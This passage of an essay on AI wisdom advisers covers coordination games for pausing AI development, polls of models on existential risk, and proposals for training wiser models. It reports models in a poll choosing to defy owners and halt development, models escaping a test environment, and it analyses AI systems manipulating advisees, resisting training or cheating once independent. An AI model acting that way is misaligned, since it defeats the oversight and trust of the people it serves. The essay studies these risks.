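Developers have an incentive to train the concern away. A company that wants its model to do AI research will see repeated warnings about that research as a fault, and can reward the model for omitting them. Another of Manheim's readers finds it hard to imagine a laboratory listening to an automated researcher that calls for a pause. The best arguments might be hard for people to follow, the staff would badly want to continue, and managers might press the staff to train the objections out of the model. The model would then have a motive to resist training or to ignore real risks.

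Outsiders would struggle to distinguish a model that has learned not to object to AI development from one that sees no danger in it. They could adapt the even-handedness test by giving a model the same evidence about two companies, one developing AI and the other a fictional technology with similar hazards, and checking whether it advises only the second to stop.

Sycophancy could have a similar effect even if the developer never addresses the subject. If a chief executive asks how to release her next model before a competitor does, a sycophantic adviser will just give her a schedule. A good doctor serves a patient's health even when the patient wants something else, and also has duties to the public, such as reporting an infectious disease. An adviser with comparable duties would answer the executive's question and also warn her that the schedule leaves no time to find out whether the model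 is safe.

Even honest advisers could fail if groups use different ones and get different advice. Cautious users might follow a cautious model while others race ahead. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. Higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

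Each company does best by matching the other's choice to pause or race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If *q* is the probability that company B pauses, company A does better by pausing when 4*q* is greater than 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above two thirds.

Now suppose B's adviser plays down the danger, so B values racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better for B whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, and both companies get 2 instead of 4. If A also valued racing alone at 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race even though they would prefer a joint pause.

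Two good advisers may not be enough either. Suppose both recommend a pause, but A sees only its own adviser's report. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B's adviser also recommended a pause, and an 80 per cent chance that B would follow such advice. That makes a 64 per cent chance that B pauses, just under the two thirds A needs, so A races. If A could read B's report, its estimate would rise to 80 per cent and it would pause. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, also finds that rival AI companies could slow down together if they had trust and transparency, according to Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*. Clark co-wrote Anthropic's report on AI that builds itself, so he has a stake in the question.

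### What current models advise

Existing models give similar estimates of existential risk from AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 0 and 70 per cent. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates.

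Such agreement would help rivals coordinate if it reflected good judgment. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written. In that case, 241 advisers who agree provide little more evidence than one. Kauk also used one English prompt and didn't ask what anyone should do about the risk.

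Opper, a company with an online tool for polling AI models, has asked them that question more directly. In *Should we pause the development of AI?*, all six models voted no, mostly on the grounds that a pause would be hard to enforce and would help less responsible developers. In another poll, Opper asked what risk of catastrophe would justify freezing capability development worldwide. Of 47 models, 25 chose a risk of 1 to 10 per cent, 21 chose a lower risk and one chose a higher one.

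GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in both polls. GPT-5.4 opposed a pause but would accept a worldwide freeze at a risk of 1 to 10 per cent, and Opus 4.6 would accept one at 0.1 to 1 per cent. These answers can be consistent, because the second question assumes that everyone stops, while the models' main objection to a pause was that others wouldn't. But the choice of question matters a great deal for Dai's proposal, because a laboratory would be advised to carry on if it asked the first, and might be told that the world should already have stopped if it asked the second.

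Opper has also asked models to imagine being an early, smarter-than-human AI whose owners dismiss its warnings and tell it to continue. When the prompt put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent, 47 of 50 models chose to stop development permanently, as did all 48 at 99.9 per cent. At 1 per cent, 28 of 46 chose to continue. An adviser should respond to the size of the risk, but the 1 per cent prompt also described a permanent halt as "potentially catastrophic", which the 10 per cent prompt did not. The polls therefore can't separate the effect of the lower risk from that of the added warning.

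These results should also be treated with caution because the votes may not be independent. In the 10 per cent poll, the published answers of GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are word for word the same, though the models come from different companies. The role the models were given also differs from an adviser's. Most chose to defy their owners, which Dai wants to avoid. Trinity Large Thinking, one of the few that chose to continue, objected that stopping would take the decision away from people.

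A better test would vary one thing at a time. Researchers could describe a risk of 1 or 10 per cent, and a pause by one company or a verified pause by all of them. They could also attribute the question to a laboratory's chief executive, a regulator or a campaigner against AI, which makes 12 versions in total. The recommendation can reasonably depend on the risk and on who else pauses, but not on who is asking.

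### Advice or the means to act on it

By the summer of 2026, some staff and leaders at AI companies were already calling for slower progress. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that it expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was then preparing to go public.

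In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that developers may have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. Turing Post describes a narrower pause, in which OpenAI stopped reward-based training of models intended for deployment while it made the training environments more secure.

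Employees of several laboratories also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to survive it. Others wanted much less. Dean W. Ball, a signer quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence.

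So there were already plenty of general warnings that the race is dangerous. OpenAI stopped some of its training after an accident it couldn't ignore, and it didn't need a rival's consent to do so. Slowing the whole field is harder. One of Dai's readers remarked that plenty of people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the world. The reader expects AI systems to differ from these people mainly in having much more influence, and fears that in most cases they would succeed in stopping development only by taking over. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, likewise treats the ability to hold back as a separate requirement from evaluating risks and making progress on safety. Better advice mostly helps with evaluating risks.

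Anthropic's stated position fits the stag hunt, since it says it would pause if others did. If that is true, proof that its rivals had stopped could influence it far more than another report on the dangers. Critics doubt that the stag hunt describes the company's real preferences. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't consider the call genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive wanted to keep going at full speed. He also called a pause "literally impossible". Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a credible pause would need agreed rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides.

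An AI adviser could still help by correcting leaders who underestimate the danger, as Forethought hopes. It could also give people who already want to slow down the more specific help they need, such as a way for two laboratories to check each other's training runs without revealing their methods. A funder could test whether current models are any good at this by having them design such a scheme and asking security experts to try to cheat it.

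## Would a wise AI be aligned with human interests?

Dai's proposal needs AI systems that advise honestly and don't use their strategic skill to take over. It would help a great deal if wisdom itself made them behave that way. People who hope so may have any of three claims in mind:

- Wisdom guarantees good aims, so a wise AI would care about people.
- Wisdom makes harmful mistakes rarer, whatever a system's aims are.
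- Wisdom helps a system with roughly good aims to apply them in new situations.

Developers could work on wisdom alone if it guaranteed good aims, but they also have to work on alignment if wisdom only helps systems whose aims are already roughly good.

### Does wisdom guarantee good aims?

Aristotle thought that nobody could have practical wisdom without being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* quotes him as saying that "Virtue makes the goal right, practical wisdom the things leading to it." A good person's upbringing has shaped what she notices and cares about, so she sees when a friend needs help. She then uses practical wisdom to find the right way to help. A man of bad character, whose passions have been badly trained, may reason just as soundly about how to get what he wants, but Aristotle calls this skill cleverness rather than practical wisdom.

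Good impulses aren't enough either. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the natural virtue people are born with from virtue in the strict sense. A kind child may make the dog ill by sharing her chocolate with it.

Aristotle rejected the idea, found in Plato's early dialogues, that virtue is just knowledge. He thought people become good by forming habits and learning to have appropriate feelings. If he was right, an AI that only learns to reason better will become clever, but its developers will still have to give it good aims.

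Psychologists disagree about whether morality is part of wisdom. Most of their models include concern for others, but a swindler could have all the abilities in the definition by Johnson and colleagues. They suggest that wisdom and morality might go together even in selfish people, because serving the common good is often in a person's own interest when she deals with the same partners repeatedly or when others know her reputation.

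The argument depends on needing those partners again. Suppose a trader earns 3 a month by dealing honestly. She can cheat once and earn 5, but after that her partner distrusts her and she earns 1 a month. If *δ* is the probability that each month of trading is followed by another, she can expect to earn 3 / (1 − *δ*) in total by being honest and 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*) by cheating. Honesty earns more when *δ* is above one half. An AI system that will soon be able to manage without people is like a trader about to leave town. Its *δ* is low, and a wise but selfish system would notice that it gains more by cheating.

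In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated goals.

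Some critics doubt that a very intelligent mind would pursue a goal like counting sand, because they think it would see that the goal is pointless. Bostrom can appeal to David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he doesn't need Hume to be right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly. Similarly, even if some moral facts move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be a superb planner without being able to understand them.

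The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it leaves open how easy it is to give a system a particular goal. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may well acquire fairly human aims. Bostrom also defines intelligence narrowly, so one could still argue that wisdom is something more. Skill at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee wisdom or benevolence. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his work, observes that we expect both to come with intelligence because that is how we picture intelligent humans.

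One way to guarantee that a wise AI would be aligned is to build morality into the definition of wisdom. Shovelain and Mckernon, in *Aligning AI by optimizing for wisdom*, define wisdom as consistency within and between an agent's values, evidence, beliefs, plans and actions, and between its values and humanity's. They give most weight to consistency with human values because they don't want to call an evil genius wise, even though he is consistent in nearly every other way. Under this definition, a system that is consistent in everything else can become wiser only by becoming better aligned.

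This definition makes every wise AI aligned, but a developer can't use it to find out whether her model is wise. Her tests may show that the model admits ignorance, considers other people's views and recovers from its mistakes. She still needs to know how likely a model with those skills is to have good aims. In people, wise reasoning and concern for others tend to go together, but human upbringing usually trains both.

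The difficulty is therefore in training. One reader of Shovelain and Mckernon's proposal thought developers could already train models for several kinds of consistency. The reader mainly worried about how developers would know that a model's stated values were close enough to human ones before training it to act on them. That training would make the model much more capable, so if its values were bad, it would pursue them more effectively.

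### Would a wiser AI avoid disasters whatever its aims?

Cotton-Barratt's example of an AI system that wipes out humanity and later regrets it seems to support the second claim, but it assumes something about what the system values. An agent can regret an action only if the action was a mistake by the agent's own standards.

| What the system values | Would it regret wiping out humanity? | What more wisdom might change |
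|---|---|---|
| People, for their own sake | Yes, because it destroyed something it cared about | It spares them |
| Something it needs people for, such as running its power stations | Yes, if it acted before it could manage without them | It waits until it can |
| Becoming a more compassionate agent | Yes, once it has become one | It reflects before doing anything irreversible |
| Only paperclips, which it can make without people | No | It makes fewer mistakes in carrying out the plan |

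A wise AI system will reliably protect people only if it already cares about them or wants to become the kind of agent that does. We can't assume that every AI system will develop better values. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. He mentions exceptions, including an agent that wants to be moved by compassion.

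Aristotle expected evil people to regret what they do. He thought their desire for more and more leaves them dissatisfied and full of self-hatred, so whatever they do fails to achieve their goals. A machine that counts sand need not have this conflict.

Cotton-Barratt's example also has a more hopeful reading. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. AI systems that learn from human writing may be similarly unclear about theirs. Such a system could have good reason to think for a long time before an irreversible act, and a wise one would recognise this.

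Greater wisdom also makes a system with bad aims more effective. Let *b* be the chance that a powerful system has such aims, *m* the chance that a well-meaning system causes a catastrophe by mistake, and *s* the chance that a badly motivated one succeeds in causing one. The total risk is

*(1 − b)m + bs*

Suppose training in wisdom reduces *m* from 10 to 2 per cent but raises *s* from 20 to 60 per cent, because a system with bad aims no longer reveals them through foolish errors. If *b*, the chance of bad aims, is 10 per cent, the total risk falls from 11 to about 8 per cent. If *b* is 30 per cent, the risk rises from 13 to about 19 per cent. With these made-up numbers, the training helps only if *b* is below one in six.

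Johnson and colleagues conclude that wise AI "must surely be preferable to folly". That holds for systems with good aims. They also acknowledge that machine wisdom might differ sharply from human wisdom. People use rules of thumb partly because thinking takes time and effort, and they rely on colleagues and institutions for much of what they know. A machine with plenty of computing power might do far more of its thinking alone. But computing costs money, and AI systems may come to rely on human institutions as people do. If so, the two kinds of wisdom could be similar.

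### Teaching strategies instead of values

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system to shorten the waiting list. She doesn't add that it shouldn't make the booking system so confusing that patients give up. A human assistant would use common sense to fill in what she left unsaid. Nobody could state every such condition in advance, and any list of conditions would go out of date. Johnson and colleagues therefore regard specifying a goal as a typical intractable problem, the kind that people solve with wisdom.

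Johnson and colleagues suspect that engineering wise social interaction may be needed "in addition to or perhaps instead of" alignment. Because people disagree about values, they would rather teach AI systems good strategies for reasoning and then place them within institutions. Governments and markets already get people with conflicting aims to behave tolerably well towards each other, and could do something similar for AI. In such a society, values could keep changing as people and machines revise their principles in light of their judgments about particular cases, and vice versa.

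This argument is strong for everyday failures. A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can warn a surgeon or ask a tax adviser to check its figures. The argument also works for the waiting list, provided that the system gives weight to what the manager meant.

The bias towards inaction that Johnson and colleagues propose makes it hard to do without alignment altogether, because someone has to train the system to give weight to human norms. The rule also needs judgment about which norms to count. If a system checks its actions against 20 norms, and each independently rules out a tenth of them, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of its actions are allowed. Real norms overlap, so more would be allowed, but a hospital's AI assistant might still do very little.

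Institutions have limits too. Johnson and colleagues explain that people keep their promises partly because others may punish them for breaking one, and partly because they would feel shame and guilt. They warn that AI systems may not share human emotions. Punishment works only on a system that people can detect, switch off or deprive of something it wants. So institutions may be enough for a system about as powerful as a company, but are much less reassuring for one that could overpower a government.

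The rest of the proposal is still valuable. Alignment doesn't need a complete list of values if the system has roughly good aims and enough wisdom to work out what they require. How it extends those aims to unfamiliar situations then becomes very important.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, examines that step in detail in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He starts from the way philosophers often take a concept that people apply confidently in familiar cases, such as knowledge or right action, and work out how it applies in strange ones. They revise their intuitions about cases and their general principles in light of each other until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Sometimes this changes an existing practice, as when someone who thought it was fine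 to eat meat decides that it is wrong.

An AI system has to extend its concepts whenever it meets a situation unlike its training. It may have learned what "honest" means from millions of ordinary conversations, then have to apply the word to a negotiation among thousands of copies of itself. Carlsmith calls philosophy "human-like" if humans would endorse it on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. For example, different ways of refining the same moral tradition could give different answers about whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. People might still care which way an AI system uses, because one of them is theirs, even if they can't describe it.

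Carlsmith divides the task into two requirements, the capability to do this kind of philosophy well and the disposition to do it when it matters. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know better than we do how humans would extend their ethics. He worries more about disposition because a superintelligence might know all this and not care, which is the orthogonality thesis applied to philosophical skill.

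For a funder, this weakens the case for simply making models better at philosophy. Carlsmith makes an exception for the earlier systems, well short of superintelligence, that people will use for safety research, because those systems may need philosophical skill sooner than they would develop it by default.

Carlsmith agrees with some versions of the common claim that alignment is partly a philosophical problem, but rejects several that are more demanding. He thinks alignment may need a lot of conceptual research that is hard to check by experiment, and that AI systems will have to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse.

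One is that developers must build an AI they would trust to rule the universe, so its values would have to be exactly right. He had argued against this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which partly critiques the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions, don't go rogue and help civilisation to improve.

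Carlsmith also argues that a concept in an AI system's instructions has to withstand only the pressure that the system actually puts on it. He is replying to Yudkowsky's argument that people couldn't even build a machine that maximises paperclips, because it would end up making strange objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. A system that avoids lying, without trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to put extreme pressure on its concept of honesty. That concept could even differ slightly from ours (Carlsmith calls this "schmonesty") and still lead to honest behaviour in the cases that matter.

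He also does not think people must answer the great questions about consciousness, moral status and decision theory before they build advanced AI, or even know a procedure that is sure to answer them. A good future probably depends on getting the answers right eventually, but for now people only need to take the next few steps well.

Carlsmith adds that the most dangerous behaviour is usually easy to classify. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone, escape from its developer's computers or lie about its motives. Aristotle similarly thought that no set of rules could settle every practical problem, but that murder and theft were always wrong. Many philosophical mistakes also do little harm, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Even serious errors are usually recoverable, unless they put the world permanently on a bad path.

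### Questions that people cannot answer for AI systems

Carlsmith's main example of a philosophical mistake that could be permanent is about manipulation. He thinks systematic manipulation of people by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but philosophers have no good account of less obvious cases, such as an emotional speech. Advanced AI systems would face such cases constantly, because they could predict people's reactions far better than any teacher or advertiser can.

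An AI system that is unsure about a philosophical question can often ask a human. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may not work for questions about manipulation: the situation may be too complicated for a human to understand, there may be no time to ask, or the way the system asks may determine the answer.

Suppose a health minister is deciding whether to approve a new vaccine. Her AI adviser can predict that she will approve it if she first hears how many lives it would save, and refuse if she first hears about the side effects. The adviser could ask which order she prefers, but it can also predict how she would answer each wording of that question. It has to choose a wording, so it needs its own idea of which influences are fair.

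Honesty raises similar problems, as do decisions that people may be unable to reverse, such as the rules for settling space or governing the world after advanced AI arrives. Carlsmith suggests postponing as many of these problems as possible. Developers would first build systems that don't go rogue and use them for work that doesn't require very human-like judgment. Those systems could then help with the harder philosophical problems. But he worries that the problem of manipulation can't wait, because the systems helping with this research would be able to manipulate the researchers.

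Carlsmith also gives a reason, besides the lack of feedback in ethics, why this may be harder to train than other conceptual work. Aliens would probably agree with us about how to judge whether a new technology is safe, because there are facts about what will happen, but they might not extend the idea of manipulation to new cases as we do. He still thinks there is plenty to try, including letting AI systems reflect on their own principles in a secure setting and seeing what they conclude.

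Dai replied that this underestimates the difficulty. A system could look philosophically competent without having learned everything that matters in human philosophy. He doubts that human ratings are safe once a system with superhuman abilities is optimising for them. If AI systems became better than people at most things while their philosophy remained distorted, he thinks it would probably be too late to stop. Another reader called a world in which superintelligent manipulation is a real problem "absurdly dangerous", and wondered whether Carlsmith thought a pause would be ideal but impossible.

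Carlsmith's plan reduces the number of philosophical problems developers must solve early. Dai's objections are strongest for the few that remain, especially manipulation, because an adviser that has learned to please its raters has already learned something close to manipulation.

### Whose wisdom counts?

Some families expect a doctor to tell them first that their father is dying, and to let them decide what he should know. Other families would call that deception. An AI system in a hospital needs to know what honesty requires in such cases, but careful people from different traditions will disagree about it.

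Carlsmith compares this problem with the familiar question of whom an AI system should be aligned to. Just as people have different values, they may have different ways of refining those values. He assumes only that the standard comes from some human or group of humans, without saying which. This is reasonable in an essay about how to steer a system at all, but it leaves open the political question of whose standard to use. Requiring the standard to be "human-like" excludes very little by itself, since, as one reader pointed out, humans also produced the worldview of the Aztecs.

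Dai takes the disagreement as evidence that much of human philosophy must be wrong, including some of its methods. He sees two choices at present and finds neither acceptable. Developers can impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else without consent, or AI systems can somehow reproduce the whole range of human traditions or a compromise between them. Another reader doubts that developers should build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, because some philosophers reject it as a method. The same objection applies to Johnson and colleagues, who want people and AI systems to move towards a shared equilibrium.

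Some disagreements don't need a single answer. The hospital's system could ask each patient, while he is still well, how much he wants to be told and who else may be told. That respects different traditions, although it favours those that let individuals decide. Asking each person doesn't work for decisions that bind everybody. If followers of one tradition want to fill the galaxy with people and followers of another want to leave it alone, a system that has to act can't satisfy both.

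### How much alignment do advisers and agents need?

An AI adviser needs less alignment than an AI agent, which acts on its own. One reason is that an adviser can tell a government how each tradition would answer and leave the choice to people, while an agent has to choose an answer itself. Another is that people can catch some of an adviser's mistakes.

Suppose an AI adviser answers ten important questions a day and gives harmful advice once in a thousand answers. If its users notice nine out of ten of these errors, they act on harmful advice about once every 2.7 years. An AI agent that makes a thousand important decisions a day at the same error rate, with nobody checking them, does harm about once a day. To be as safe as the adviser, the agent could make only one harmful decision in a million.

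An adviser's advantage over an agent depends on its users being able to notice its errors. If it can word its advice so that the health minister approves whatever it recommends, her approval is no longer a check. An adviser therefore needs only a rough grasp of most human values, but its standards on honesty and manipulation have to be about as high as an agent's. An agent also needs aims that remain good when it has money, computers or weapons and nobody to ask.

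Johnson and colleagues expect AI to remain a tool that supports human wisdom, at least in the medium term. They also write that AI systems increasingly act as agents, and Kirgis and colleagues had already given an AI agent six days to do research on its own. A company can turn an AI adviser into an agent by letting it carry out its own recommendations, often without retraining the model. The model's safety record as an adviser would then be weak evidence of the aims it pursues when nobody reviews its decisions.

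## Choosing how to make models wiser

A laboratory that wants wiser advice from its model can retrain it or change only the steps it follows. A funder comparing these options needs to know what each would cost, whether anyone has tested it, what other abilities it would improve, and how to tell if it has failed.

### Leong's four approaches

Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four ways of training a model to give wise advice. He calls his ratings of them "hot-takes".

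His favourite approach is imitation, in which the laboratory chooses people it considers wise and trains a separate model on what each has said and written. A health minister could put her question to a model of an epidemiologist and a model of an economist, and have the two debate it.

Leong thinks imitation is safer because the model learns to predict what the epidemiologist would say. If it cheats, it produces a poor imitation of her, which is less harmful than a persuasive falsehood about vaccines. Developers can also check the model's predictions against writing of hers that they held back from training, or by asking her. They can interview her about the questions where the model's predictions are least certain, and ask her to reconsider places where she seems to contradict herself. Leong also expects users to be less trusting, because the imitated advisers will often disagree.

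But the wisest people may refuse to take part, and those who have died can't answer new questions. A model of someone hostile to the user might act on that hostility. Somebody also has to decide who is wise. Leong replies that every method involves such a choice and that imitation at least makes the choice visible. One of the competition's judges found his overview more valuable than his case for imitation, and wasn't convinced that imitation was the best approach. Leong has since broadened his interest to wise advisers of all kinds.

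In what he calls the direct approach, people write examples of wise advice and rate the model's answers, and the laboratory trains the model to earn high ratings. Laboratories already train models this way, so the approach is very feasible. However, wisdom is unusually hard to rate, and the wording of a question often reveals what the user hopes to hear. Combining many raters' views can also produce bad advice. Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but someone who follows half of each one's advice may achieve neither.

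The principled approach is to work out a theory of what wisdom is and then build a model on that theory. If this succeeded, the model would give the most coherent advice, but Leong expects that a team would never get close to finishing the theory. A partial theory would have huge blind spots, and people would probably still have to rate how well the model followed it.

AI companies already use written principles without a full theory of wisdom. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but lists a few things Claude must never do. It also asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs and not to manipulate people. OpenAI uses a similar document, the Model Spec, to set out whose instructions take priority and to tell models to express uncertainty, ask questions when a request is unclear and avoid sycophancy. These documents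 describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the tests of agents that left out their doubts suggest that models often don't behave that way.

Leong's last option, the scattergun approach, gives the model a fixed collection of principles and anecdotes and trains it to pick the ones that suit the decision. The model can still choose selectively, but it can't invent a manipulative argument. However, the advice is general, so a mayor who reads "measure twice, cut once" still has to work out what to measure. Leong would let a second, deliberately limited model add notes on how to apply each principle or anecdote.

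### Datasets of component skills

Recchia proposes collecting examples of error detection, task decomposition, accumulating errors and misleading statements. Nobody would have to rate wisdom, and philosophers could start now because the work needs little money and no access to unpublished models. One judge objected that success would depend almost entirely on the content of the examples, and that the proposal hadn't established whether more data would help with wisdom at all.

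He has since helped to build some of the data. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where its reasoning went wrong. Leading models varied in how well they criticised the solutions. The datasets can therefore measure error detection, but that doesn't show whether training on them would improve a model's judgment.

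*Mis-prompt* (2025) does include training. It provides 14,696 requests that contain an error, each paired with a good response. The 13 models tested were poor at handling errors they hadn't been told to look for, especially at correcting them and guiding the user. Further training on the examples improved the nine open models. But a GPT model generated much of the material, which people then corrected, so some of the improvement may come from learning patterns specific to these examples.

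To get broader transfer, Celotti and Viviani (2026) trained models on automatically generated logic games, some with valid arguments and some with fallacies. They report that this made the models better at detecting misinformation. Recchia's proposal needs this kind of transfer, because a model that finds only the kinds of errors it was trained on won't help with an unfamiliar decision.

### Rewards for honest confidence

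The best experimental evidence is about teaching models calibration, or how sure they should be. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains why ordinary training can make calibration worse while improving accuracy. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident mistake gets the same score as a tentative one.

Developers can add a penalty for misplaced confidence. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the model's stated confidence. One possible reward is

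*c − (p − c)²*

A wrong answer then earns −0.81 if the model was 90 per cent sure, but only −0.04 if it was 20 per cent sure.

The choice of reward can decide whether the skill carries over to other subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compared two rewards for training a model on trivia, one using the Brier score and the other using a target based on entropy, a measure of how widely the possible answers are spread. On new trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 42 percentage points to 16 with the Brier reward and to 7 with the entropy reward. On school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the gap fell from 32 points to 3 with the entropy reward but was 33 with the Brier reward.

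Forecasting is closer to real decisions, but a prediction can't be rewarded until the outcome is known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, avoided the wait by generating questions automatically from past news. Their model could search only a stored collection of articles, so it couldn't look up what happened next. The small model matched much larger commercial ones at predicting events from May to August 2025. Its improved calibration also carried over to other popular tests.

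*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a similar success. After training on about 2,100 questions, a small open model roughly tied with Claude Opus on 265 new ones and beat several other leading models, at about 5 per cent of the running cost. The researchers had also chosen in advance to look at the 104 questions on which the market was undecided. The small model's error score on these was 0.274 and Opus's was 0.281 (lower is better). That lead of 0.007 could easily be luck, because the margin of error would be about 0.02 even if the difference between the two models' scores varied by only 0.1 from question to question.

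The most reliable gains were in calibration and in how often the model submitted a forecast. When it had neither a search tool nor the market price, its calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.103. The training may therefore have improved how it reports uncertainty more than what it knows about the world. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that one model of this kind had not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

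So training can improve some parts of judgment on new problems. But none of these experiments tested advice on a whole decision, such as whether to give AI systems rights, and there is little evidence that training can produce wise judgment as a whole.

### Training a model to choose its strategy

Johnson and colleagues object to training that rewards only the answer, because an answer may please a judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest training a model first to recognise which strategy suits a situation, and then to carry it out. If a nurse asks about an unusual combination of drugs, the first stage would reward the model for recognising that it should defer to a pharmacist, and the second for telling the nurse exactly what to ask the pharmacist. Developers could then see which stage had failed. They could score the model against what a wise person would do, or by whether its explanation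 is acceptable.

Johnson and colleagues also list changes to a model's design, in case training isn't enough. The system could stop whenever its confidence fell below a set level, then try again or look for outside confirmation. It could keep a reliability score for each source and lower the score of sources that led it into errors. It could use idle periods to replay past work, test different lines of reasoning against each other and update its confidence. They call these ideas speculative. A laboratory would also have to spend far more on a new design than on a new dataset.

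### Workflows around an existing model

In *Designing Artificial Wisdom*, Jordan Arel proposes leaving the model as it is and improving the procedure around it. In his example, a research organisation has a model generate thousands of research ideas, inspired by sources such as the 1,000 most popular Wikipedia pages. The model drops the weak ideas, improves the rest, lists their pros and cons, and checks the reports for common biases. The remaining ideas compete in pairs until there are about a hundred left, which people then evaluate.

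Anyone can start on a workflow without training a model, and it can improve when a better model comes out. People can read every step, though the model's work within a step stays hidden and its stated reasons may be made up. Arel worries about wasting productive researchers' time and suggests that newcomers first show that a few workflows are useful. A judge found the scheme reasonable but fairly vague.

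Arel didn't test his proposal, but he suggests measuring it by the large errors it prevents. For example, suppose a workflow finds a flaw that would have cost a city $10 million, and there was a 30 per cent chance that nobody else would have noticed it. The workflow then gets credit for $3 million. The 30 per cent is a guess, and people who like the workflow will tend to guess high.

Even one extra step can change a model's behaviour. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which asking a model "could you be wrong?" led it to bring up possible errors and biases. A similar instruction made GPT-5 warn users about far more of its wrong answers, but the model also gave fewer right answers, so anyone who adds such a step should measure both effects.

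### Comparing the options

The costs and side effects below are rough judgments.

| Option | Cost | Evidence | Likely side effects | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating wise people | High, mostly their time | Argument only | The model copies their faults | The people reject the answers given in their name |
| Rating answers for wisdom | Moderate | The method changes behaviour, but wisdom is hard to rate | Sycophancy and persuasion | Ratings rise but outcomes don't improve |
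| Working out the principles | Years of research | Argument only | Hard to predict | The team never has a model to test |
| Choosing from fixed sayings | Low | Argument only | Small | Users can't apply the sayings |
| Datasets of component skills | Low to moderate | Some gains from training | Agents may finish longer harmful tasks | The model finds only familiar errors |
| Rewarding honest confidence | Low | Gains on new questions, some in new subjects | Small, unless agents use it to steer themselves | Calibration is good in one subject and poor in others |
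| Training the choice of strategy | Moderate | A proposal | General reasoning may improve too | The model names the right strategy and doesn't follow it |
| Workflows | Low | Mostly from coding and other narrow tasks | The same steps may improve harmful plans | Decisions take longer and are no better |

A funder with little money should start with workflows, small datasets and confidence training, because she can find out within months whether they work. She should also run a small trial of imitation with a few living volunteers. Training on ratings of wisdom is the easiest option to scale up, but it is also the one she is most likely to think has worked when it has failed.

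### One project from start to finish

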